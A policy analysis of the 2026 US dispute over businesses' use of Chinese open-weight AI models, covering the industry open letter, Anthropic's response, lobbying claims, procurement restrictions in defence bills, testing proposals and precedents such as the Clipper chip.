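- The Commerce Department could put several Chinese developers on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish a warning that would discourage companies from using Chinese models.
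- An executive order could allow American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could restrict the models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

Officials who thought regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by July 2026. Officials who saw Chinese AI mainly as a security threat had become more vocal.

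On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that distilled American models covertly and on an industrial scale. But Kratsios defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the administration punish Chinese developers without broadly restricting open models.

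Start-ups were the first businesses to respond as a group. Also on 22 July, the newly formed Little Tech Association sent the administration a letter from 179 of them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). They warned that losing access to foreign models would be a "tax on intelligence". Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. He was probably exaggerating, because some closed models cost no more than the Chinese ones, but a young company with little cash might not survive a few months of rebuilding its product.

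Larger companies followed on 24 July with "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", the letter that Nvidia and others had signed. Its first 25 signatories did not include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, and SpaceX signed later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and the final list has 273.

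### Who signed

The table groups the signatories by their main business. The counts are approximate because many companies are in several businesses. Microsoft, for example, rents out computing power, sells office software and develops models, but it appears only under cloud computing.

| Main business | First 25 signatories | Final 273 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, computers and network equipment | 2 | 13 |
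| Cloud computing and hosting | 2 | 31 |
| Developing models | 6 | 32 |
| Tools for building and running software or AI | 2 | 68 |
| Security | 1 | 12 |
| Other products and services that can use AI | 6 | 68 |
| Investment | 3 | 9 |
| Nonprofits, associations and communities | 3 | 13 |
| Unclear | 0 | 27 |

The first four rows are the supply side of the market and account for slightly more than half of the final list. Downstream users, in the sixth row, make up about a quarter. Their share was almost the same among the first 25 signatories, listed in PYMNTS's *Microsoft and Nvidia Lead Push Against US Open-Source AI Restrictions*, so users backed the letter from the start. Some toolmakers also build on models they did not train, so a broader definition of downstream user would give a higher figure.

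Most of the 68 downstream users sell software, including SAP, Workday, Zoom, Dropbox and AI start-ups such as Replit and Perplexity. Only about ten do most of their business outside software and AI, among them DoorDash, Uber, Pinterest, Spotify, Siemens and Comcast. The signatories wrote that America would win by spreading AI to "factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms, and main street businesses". Siemens could represent factories, but no hospital, farm or school signed.

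Airbnb and Anysphere, two of the three companies whose use of Chinese models the House committees described in most detail, did not sign either. The committees had begun collecting evidence months earlier, which may have made both companies wary of drawing attention. SpaceX, which was due to buy Anysphere, did sign. So did DoorDash, the third company. According to Fortune (2026), its leaders planned to keep the most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to cheaper Chinese open models. The heaviest users of Chinese models were therefore not always the most willing to defend open weights in public.

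A signature is also weak evidence of how much a company cared. By the end of July, one more signature could hardly have changed the odds of a ban. Companies that signed late may have wanted to support open models, please Microsoft or Nvidia, or avoid being asked why they hadn't signed. The list doesn't show which of them used Chinese models or whether any had contacted an official.

### Who organised the letter and what they stood to gain

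The letter names no author. Willison wrote that Microsoft "shepherded" it, while *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) described a coalition led by both companies. Microsoft published the letter on its website, handled enquiries about it and eventually announced there that it had stopped adding names. Huang called it "a letter Nvidia signed", which suggests that Nvidia was not the only author and may not have written any of it. There is good evidence that Microsoft organised the letter, but it doesn't show who wrote the text.

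Both companies had commercial reasons to promote open weights. According to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Nvidia wants cheap models to raise demand for its chips, and in the longer term it worries that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on it, partly by designing their own chips. Companies that run open models could therefore eventually become its main customers.

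Microsoft's interests are more mixed, because it has invested billions of dollars in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight days before the letter, Fortune reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had urged businesses to use software that lets them switch between AI providers, so that they aren't locked into one. Microsoft sells such software, so it can earn money from a customer who leaves OpenAI for an open model, as long as the customer stays on Microsoft's cloud.

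Replit, a coding platform that builds on other companies' models, gave the clearest account of why a downstream user might value Chinese models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that they could put pressure on prices, and that Kimi K3 had been "pretty exceptional" at design in early tests. Replit would have lost both benefits under a ban on Chinese models, but not under a rule that restricted only American open models.

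Businesses also had a recent reason to distrust closed models. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls had forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. PYMNTS cited a 10 July report that such restrictions were increasing companies' interest in open models. A group of senators similarly warned the administration that sudden limits on American models would create "an opening for the PRC", Fortune reported. A company that had lost access to Fable might have wanted an open model as a backup, even if it did not use open models day to day.

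### What the signatories asked for

The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. Nvidia and the cloud companies would gain directly from the second request because they supply computing power.

On security, they argued that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe, because attackers can still breach it and it can fail in ways that outsiders can't see. If most of the economy depended on a few closed models, each would become a single point of failure. This is a good argument against relying only on closed models, but a weaker one for publishing every open model, because having several suppliers doesn't make any one of their models harder to misuse.

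The Nvidia letter also defends distillation as a normal way to improve and evaluate models. It accepts that companies may have a legitimate complaint when someone unlawfully extracts value from their closed models, but asks for targeted legal and commercial remedies.

Shepard noted that the signatories mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. The start-ups had been much more direct. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quoted their request for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", which the larger coalition never made.

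This omission made the letter easier to sign. A company could support it without defending a Chinese supplier or admitting that it had one, and OpenAI could sign while continuing to criticise Chinese developers. But the omission also made the letter less useful to anyone who depended on Qwen or Kimi, because the government could have granted every request in it and still banned both.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

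On 27 July Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that develops open tools for finding and fixing security flaws. It had more than 35 founding partners, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*, and the list later grew to about 120. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join. OpenAI and Google had signed the letter, but joining the alliance probably required more of a company.

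Several members have contributed to the work. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is working on a standard for verifying the identity of AI agents, and Hugging Face has offered a software foundation a safe file format for model weights. SpaceX's AI division has published the code of its coding agent and plans to publish the weights of Grok. A strong American open model could matter more to downstream users than the lobbying does.

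The alliance also has a political purpose. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its main example is Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 to examine more than 17,000 actions by the intruder in July, though it doesn't mention that GLM 5.2 is Chinese. The example supports access to capable open models, but not necessarily to every future one, since a stronger model could also help attackers.

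Downstream users are more visible in the alliance than in most lobbying records. DoorDash, Uber, Pinterest, Siemens and SAP joined, as did Visa and Capital One, which had not signed the letter. A bank or payments company may find it easier to support open models on cybersecurity grounds than in a dispute over trade with China. Airbnb and Anysphere again did not join.

Nvidia said anyone could use the tools its partners developed. A company that doesn't join can therefore benefit almost as much as one that does, so the tools are not a selective incentive in Olson's sense. The alliance may last longer than a letter, but it depends on a few large companies continuing to pay for the work.

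### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei answered the letter on the evening of 27 July. In the statement Anthropic published, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He proposed three other measures.

The first was to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and prevent smuggling. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, because the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trained in secret and gave only to the army. China makes few advanced chips, so he thinks chip controls would do more than a ban on downloads.

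The second was action against industrial-scale distillation. Amodei argued that distillation lets Chinese developers get within a few months of American ones with far fewer chips than they would otherwise need. Anthropic had already written to US lawmakers accusing Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. The third was mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei said testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

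None of these measures would prohibit DoorDash from using a Chinese model it already had. But the first two are meant to slow Chinese developers, so the next version might arrive later or be worse. Testing could have the same effect if a developer failed or refused to take part. A downstream user that depends on regular improvements could therefore lose a lot even without a ban on business use.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control over their data. He and the signatories also supported targeted remedies for unlawful distillation. They disagreed about the burden of proof. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted capable models to pass tests before release. He didn't accept that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as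 likely.

The disagreement is partly about evidence. In cybersecurity, companies can observe attacks and defences and change the rules as they learn. In biology, where Amodei expected attacks to outpace defences, waiting for demonstrated harm could be disastrous. The signatories' best example, the intrusion at Hugging Face, did not involve biology. But the case for mandatory testing depends on having tests that can detect the danger and foreign developers who agree to take them, and Amodei could not show that either condition would be met.

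### Did the closed developers lobby for restrictions?

On 19 July, before the letter appeared, David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump on AI, wrote on X that the two leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies had proposed banning open models.

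Other journalists reported narrower requests. The Information wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic shared a lobbying agenda in Washington. They wanted the government to review their own models and those of competitors such as Meta and SpaceX, and were warning officials about Chinese open models. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter.

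OpenAI's public position was ambiguous. One of its executives warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open models, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and that the United States needed a national framework for evaluating new models (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*), but OpenAI had not explained how open models would fit into that framework. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, but his denial did not cover anyone else at the company.

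These accounts don't necessarily contradict one another. A company can oppose a ban on open weights while asking for sanctions on a particular Chinese developer or safety reviews for its rivals. Amodei openly asked for action on distillation and for testing. If the Times's sources meant those measures by "restrictions", his denial is consistent with their account. If they meant a ban on American businesses' use of Chinese models, either the sources or Amodei was wrong, because he explicitly rejected such a ban. The claim about repeated proposals is harder to assess because it comes from one anonymous person and doesn't distinguish the companies from their allies.

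OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about how strict testing should be. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill that required independent tests every six months and allowed the state's attorney general to sue. OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision. If both companies had mainly wanted to burden open rivals, one might expect OpenAI to have supported the stricter bill, though it would also have had to comply.

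In effect, Sacks was accusing the companies of attempted capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, proving capture would also require evidence that policy had moved towards what the companies wanted, and no general restriction on open weights had followed. Anthropic was also badly placed to influence the administration. The Pentagon had blacklisted it in February, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, and the Commerce Department had imposed the June export controls over its objections. OpenAI had better connections, partly through Brockman's large donations to pro-Trump causes, but these are evidence only that it had access.

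### Did the letter stop a ban?

In early August the administration finished its framework for reviewing advanced models, under which developers can voluntarily submit closed models to the government before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. By autumn there was still no general ban on Chinese open models, but in November the House committees were recommending restrictions that businesses had feared in July.

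The order of events is consistent with the letter having worked, but the administration had already begun to make the distinction the signatories asked for. Two days before the letter appeared, Kratsios publicly separated illicit distillation from open development. A White House official had also called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" before the letter and said that nobody had seriously discussed a blanket one, according to The Next Web's article on the start-ups. That statement isn't conclusive, because officials have reasons to deny plans they later drop.

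Relations with Beijing offer another explanation. A committee of US officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid friction with China, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cited Reuters. That report appeared on 17 June, more than five weeks before the letter. TechRepublic reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 27 July, which gave the administration another reason for caution.

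This explains the delay over the Entity List better than it explains the failure of the other plans. A warning to American companies would have annoyed Beijing less than blacklisting 100 Chinese ones, yet the administration dropped the warning too. Bessent's public threats also suggest that officials would accept some friction, although making a threat risks much less than imposing a sanction.

Division inside the administration explains more of what happened than the letter does. Officials who opposed regulation had stopped all four proposals of 2025 without a 273-name letter. Technology companies may have influenced those officials in private, so this doesn't rule out lobbying in general. But since four similar plans had already failed, the failure of a fifth is little evidence that the letter made a difference. The main reason to think that the 2026 dispute could have ended differently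 is that some of the people who had blocked the earlier plans were gone, though Sacks remained influential and still opposed restrictions.

The difficulty of enforcement probably also mattered. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported that a complete ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. But the government could much more easily stop large hosts and listed companies from using a model, and the proposed executive order on hosting would have done something close to that. Enforcement problems therefore explain why officials would choose a narrower measure, but not why they would decide against any measure at all.

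On 23 July, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies reported in a joint evaluation that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at cyberattacks than other leading models. This weakened the security case for an emergency ban, at least for that model.

| Explanation | Evidence from before the letter | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | None | Why similar plans failed in 2025 |
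| Avoiding friction with Beijing | The delayed DeepSeek listing | Why officials also dropped a mere warning |
| Division inside the administration | Four blocked plans | Whether the remaining opponents could have blocked a fifth |
| Difficulty of enforcement | Moonshot's plan to publish the weights | Why there was no rule for large hosts |
| Kimi K3's weaker cyber abilities | The joint evaluation of 23 July | Restraint towards earlier Chinese models |

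If the letter had an effect, it was most likely on the August framework. OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly wanted the reviews to cover more of their competitors' models, and officials were finishing the text in the week after the letter. The administration could have invited American developers such as Meta and Nvidia to submit open models before release, but it left them out. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". The danger of a closed oligopoly was also one of the signatories' main themes.

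Even here, the administration may have decided for its own reasons, since it had supported open weights since its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The framework's omission of Chinese models can be explained without politics, because the framework depends on developers' cooperation and Moonshot had little reason to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer, who advises on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. An earlier draft that covered open models, or an official who said that the companies had changed the administration's mind, would be stronger evidence that the letter had influenced the decision.

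The letter's effect on other companies is easier to see. OpenAI and Google joined within three days. Amodei wrote that he was stating his opposition to bans "so that there is no doubt", and cited both the letter and the accusations against Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) also presented his statement as a rejection of those accusations. After 27 July, officials who wanted a general ban could not cite public support from any of the three leading closed developers.

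But a general ban had the fewest public defenders of any measure. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred targeted bans on particular models. A person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies would be "slower and more durable" than a ban. The letter gave officials little reason to abandon targeted measures, because it did not mention Chinese models and accepted targeted action on distillation. If the administration listed Moonshot for distilling Fable, it could still say that it supported open weights, but DoorDash and Anysphere might have to look for another model.

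## Restrictions that advanced despite the coalition

After the open letter of July 2026, American businesses could still use Chinese open-weight models. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). But members of Congress and the security agencies were pursuing narrower measures, most of them about government purchasing. Only the first measure in the table was law by early December, and Congress had passed it before the summer's dispute began.

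| Measure | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | Restricts the Pentagon's use of AI from DeepSeek and its backer | Law |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Adds ten Chinese developers and models derived from theirs | Part of the committee's June bill; Congress had not passed the final act |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Bars all federal agencies from using restricted foreign models or software built on them | Introduced on 1 October |
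| Joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI | Gives security advice | Published in September; not binding |
| House report's 12 recommendations | Would limit and expose the use of Chinese models | Published on 20 November; no legal force |
| Bill to promote American open models | Encourages their use and publicises the risks of Chinese ones | Advancing in Congress in September |
| Testing of all sufficiently capable models | Would come before release, for open and closed models alike | Proposal |

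### The defence bill

Congress sets Pentagon policy each year in a defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal 2026 covers AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. Section 1651 of the Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would add Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi, according to the text in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

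The 2026 act told the defence secretary only to consider issuing guidance on AI from a wider group of companies. Section 1651 would make the guidance mandatory. The group would include any AI company based in China or on certain US government screening lists, so the rule would cover new Chinese AI start-ups without another vote.

The Senate committee finished its bill in mid-June, a month before Moonshot released Kimi K3. The House passed its version on 22 July, two days before Nvidia and the other signatories published their letter. Section 1651 was therefore not a response to the summer's dispute, and by then the coalition could change it only in the negotiations between the two chambers.

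The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House released one the same day and that differences remained. Negotiators often rewrite or drop provisions, so section 1651 is better evidence of what the Senate committee wanted in June than of what the final law will contain.

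A restriction inside a defence bill is harder to stop than one on its own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers intelligence, water projects and forests, and authorises more than $1.1 trillion in spending. A company that hosts Qwen could not expect Congress to reject the whole bill over one section. Defenders of an existing policy usually have many chances to block a proposal, but here they would have to persuade a few negotiators to remove the section.

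### How a rule on derivative models reaches an American seller

Section 1651 also covers derivative models. It defines these as models whose weights, parameters or training outputs come "in whole or in material part" from another model, whether through fine-tuning, compression, distillation, merging or any other technique.

Suppose a software company in Ohio fine-tunes a small Qwen model to sort repair reports, and sells the product to factories and to an air force base. The rule would reach it in four steps:

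1. Alibaba is on the list, so Qwen is covered.
2. The company's version keeps most of what Qwen learned, so it is a derivative and is covered too, even if it runs in Ohio and sends nothing to China.
3. The company produces a derivative, so it becomes a "covered artificial intelligence company", the same category as Alibaba.
4. Under section 1652 of the same bill, the company would have to give the Pentagon a list of the software, data and hardware behind its AI before it could win or renew a contract. It would also have to be able to supply an updated list within 48 hours.

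The third step could go furthest because the label attaches to the company as well as the model. Depending on the guidance, it might affect another product that the company built entirely on an American model. Anysphere would face this problem because its Composer 2 is built on a Moonshot model. Anysphere's prospective owner, SpaceX, is a large defence contractor and would have a strong reason to change the base model.

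The bill doesn't say how much is "material". The Ohio company would be far below the European Commission's threshold of a third of the original training compute, but section 1651 would clearly cover it. A harder case is an American model trained from scratch, partly on text written by DeepSeek's models. Distillation counts, but the developer may not know how much of its training text came from those models. A cautious contractor would probably ask for a written assurance, which some developers couldn't honestly give.

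The company's response would depend on its customers. If Qwen saves it $200,000 a year and the air force contract earns it $300,000 in profit, it will replace Qwen, probably for the factories as well, because maintaining two versions is expensive. A competitor with no government customers can keep Qwen and has little reason to object. One part of the prohibition would take effect after 90 days, about half the time DoorDash said it might need to replace its most deeply embedded Chinese model.

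A procurement ban can divide downstream users by whom they sell to, much as a capability threshold divides them by which models they use. Many users don't sell to the government and lose nothing from the ban. Those that do can usually comply, and complaining would reveal to the Pentagon that they use a Chinese model.

### From the Pentagon to other buyers

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. Agencies across the federal government would have to remove AI applications from "foreign entities of concern" and stop buying software that relies on their models. The White House budget office would have 60 days after enactment to issue the rules. The bill makes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

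The bill covers software that uses a restricted model, even if the company hasn't changed the model's weights. Zhou expects such rules to have a chilling effect on firms that serve federal agencies or regulated industries, even while private use remains legal.

Support from both parties doesn't mean the bill will pass. In June 2025 the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House select committee on China introduced a similar proposal, the No Adversarial AI Act. It would have barred agencies from using AI from companies such as DeepSeek unless Congress and the budget office approved, MeriTalk reported. More than a year later, a government-wide ban was still a proposal, but the narrower Pentagon rule on DeepSeek had become law as part of a defence act.

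The House committees' November report recommends restrictions that go beyond government purchases. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main recommendations: bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, evaluate Chinese models systematically, set a standard for where models come from, and require an AI bill of materials. The infrastructure recommendation could affect an electricity company that has never sold anything to the government. How many businesses it affected would depend on which functions counted as sensitive, since such a company might use Qwen to answer billing questions but not to control the grid.

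Even without a ban, disclosure through a bill of materials would let a bank refuse a product like Composer 2 or demand a discount, and some suppliers would change models before any customer asked. Disclosure could also bring the coalition new members, because some businesses would learn that they depend on Chinese models and that restrictions could hurt them.

### The agencies' advisory and the attacks in South Korea

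In 2025 officials dropped a plan for the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office to warn companies about Chinese models. In September 2026 the NSA published a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the House Homeland Security Committee used it as evidence in the investigation of Chinese models. Businesses don't have to follow an advisory, but a company that ignored one and then suffered a breach might have to explain why to customers, insurers or a court, so its lawyers may prefer another model.

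The evidence about the models' abilities had also changed. In July, British and American testers found Kimi K3 significantly worse at cyberattacks than other leading models. By November, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified a newer Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. According to the House report, anyone can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

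In late September and early October, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is close to the kind of incident that could make the coalition lose its advantage, but two months later the United States had not imposed a general ban in response. The victims were abroad, and attackers might have succeeded with other tools. Gottheimer and LaLota introduced their bill while the attacks were still coming to light, so they had probably drafted it beforehand.

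### American substitutes

Restrictions on Chinese models are easier to accept when a good American alternative exists. On 29 July, five days after the open letter, Senator Tom Cotton asked the commerce secretary for broader limits on government contractors' use of Chinese models and stronger support for American AI, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees also proposed an American open-weight initiative. They had asked whether US policy was forcing companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

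The Senate's defence bill also contains an incentive. Section 1646 would require the Pentagon to offer more kinds of model on its internal AI platform and remove barriers to small suppliers. A start-up that lost access to Qwen might gain a chance to sell to the Pentagon.

Private money was arriving sooner. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion for each query, which makes it cheaper to run than if it used them all. Reflection designed it for coding and agents, so it could suit a company like Anysphere better than one that only needs to summarise support calls. Nvidia was also reportedly considering whether to invest more or to hire Reflection's core team. If it hired the team, users would have to hope that Nvidia kept improving Beam.

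In Peltzman's terms, this support lets a government win over part of the opposition by compensating it, but only partly. Promoting American models doesn't reimburse a business for repeating its fine-tuning and tests, and the business still has to find out whether the substitute works as well. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities would keep prioritizing lower upfront costs over security. If he is right, they will switch voluntarily only if the American models are cheap as well as safe.

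### Testing a model that nobody can recall

Proposals to test models before release come from a different concern and would apply to American open models too. Dario Amodei called for such tests in July, and in November he proposed legislation for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

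Because nobody can undo the release of an open model that testers wrongly passed, it needs a harder test than a closed model of the same ability:

- Testers should remove the model's refusals first, because some users will.
- They should fine-tune it on specialist material and give it tools, to see what a determined attacker could add.
- They should leave a margin for techniques that people will invent after the release.

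Open developers could fairly complain that this would fail some models that might never cause harm. That complaint is weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A power to block training would apply even earlier, before there were any weights to publish.

Testing works less well for foreign developers because the US government can't require them to take part. Without Chinese cooperation, the main burden would fall on American developers and on companies that lawfully use Chinese models.

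Businesses that use smaller models don't appear to have objected to these proposals as a group. Some of them probably signed the July letter, but it doesn't distinguish them from users of the largest models. They have little reason to object if a capability threshold would exempt the model they use. But their silence is only weak evidence that they consent, because nobody can tell which models are exempt until legislators choose a threshold. Section 1651 has no such threshold, so it treats a tiny Qwen model the same as Kimi K3.

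### Changes in Chinese supply

American users could lose access to Chinese models even without an American ban. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. This would conflict with its stated aim of building an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", so it might restrict only the best models and leave the mid-range ones open. Existing copies would keep working, but lobbying in Washington would not help users get the next version.

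Some Chinese developers' new licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which could also weaken the coalition. A business that has to pay for Qwen saves less by using it and has less reason to defend it. If businesses did pay, the US government could use its emergency economic powers to block the payments.

American developers are also trying to make Chinese models harder to improve through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In October, Anthropic said outsiders could now extract 90 to 99 percent less of Claude's reasoning. It had limited changes to conversation histories, looked for bulk extraction and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic conceded that this could disrupt legitimate customers, and warned that distillation would move to less protected services unless other companies did the same. David Sacks suggested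 that such defences could reduce the need for government action. Users of Chinese models might then avoid a ban but get slower improvements in new versions.

Congress has also considered acting against distillation. A draft bill by Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg News' *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The signatories of the July letter had already accepted the principle of acting against improper copying.

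### Defending open weights without defending Qwen

The measures that advanced mostly target particular suppliers, and none would ban open weights in general. This fits a coalition that defends open models in general but not every supplier of them, since its largest backers can also sell chips and servers to people who run American models.

The invented host from the discussion of Olson's theory had $360 million of revenue at stake over three years and would pay for $2 million of lobbying against a ban on open models. If all that revenue came from Chinese models, and 80 percent of it would move to American open models after a ban on Chinese ones, the host would lose $72 million. Raising the chance of stopping the ban by one percentage point would then be worth $720,000, so the host would no longer pay for even the first $1 million of lobbying.

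The host's 100 customers would still face switching costs of $4 million each. The same percentage point would be worth $4 million to them collectively but only $40,000 to each, so no customer would pay for the lobbying on its own. A good American substitute can therefore remove the host's reason to lobby while its customers still face switching costs.

There is no evidence that the coalition accepted restrictions on its Chinese suppliers as part of a bargain. Its members were never united on the issue, as the start-ups' separate letter had shown, and companies may have lobbied privately against section 1651. Congress had restricted DeepSeek at the Pentagon before the coalition existed, so procurement rules might have spread whatever the coalition wrote.

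A ban on hosting Chinese models for private customers would be a better test of the coalition. Cloud companies would have to decide whether to defend Qwen by name, and downstream users would learn whether their allies' support for open weights included the Chinese models those users run.

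## Precedents from open-source software: encryption, software patents and the Cyber Resilience Act

The signatories of the July 2026 letter appealed to the history of open-source software, whose developers publish the source code (the instructions programmers write) and let anyone use and change it. Businesses built on such software for decades before they built on open weights. In three disputes, they and their allies fought rules that would have restricted freely published code or made it riskier to write.

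| Dispute | Proposed rule | Main opponents | Outcome | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption, 1991–2000 | Government access to encrypted calls; limits on exporting strong encryption | Technology companies, business users, civil-liberties groups | Government dropped the access plan and most export limits | Almost 27 years, with conditions |
| EU software patents, 2002–2005 | A common EU rule on patents for inventions that use software | Small software firms, open-source groups | Parliament rejected it | 21 years, though patent offices still grant such patents |
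| EU Cyber Resilience Act, 2022–2026 | Security duties for products containing software | Open-source foundations | Became law, with most duties on companies that sell products | Main duties start in December 2027 |

### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the work of guessing it. By 1991 companies needed encryption to protect their computer networks, and the programmer Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. American police and intelligence agencies feared they would no longer be able to eavesdrop.

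In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies that would combine the halves when police had legal authority to listen. Phone makers could ignore the chip, but the government planned to buy enough phones containing it to make it the standard (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History?*).

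Only two of the 320 comments the government received were favourable. Twenty-six computer companies, including Apple, IBM and AT&T, criticised the plan through their trade association, although AT&T had agreed to put the chip in its own phones. A poll in March 1994 found that 80 percent of Americans opposed the plan.

The government had already made the chip a federal standard that February. In June Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access. Few customers wanted the chip, and the plan failed. Since the protests had not stopped officials from adopting the standard, the flaw and the lack of buyers probably mattered at least as much as the lobbying.

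Opponents of surveillance also lost that year when Congress required telephone carriers to build wiretapping into their networks. Privacy groups won a clause exempting carriers from decrypting what customers had encrypted themselves. Despite that clause, Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, count the law as a major victory for the government.

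### How export controls affected businesses at home

The export rules were a more effective tool for officials. They classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence for each foreign customer and seldom got one for keys longer than 40 bits. A 1992 personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month.

Americans could legally use stronger encryption at home. But the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making a second version for domestic customers was expensive, so many customers in the United States got the weak export version. A bank that exported no software therefore had a stake in the export rules, much as Airbnb has a stake in rules that apply only to model developers.

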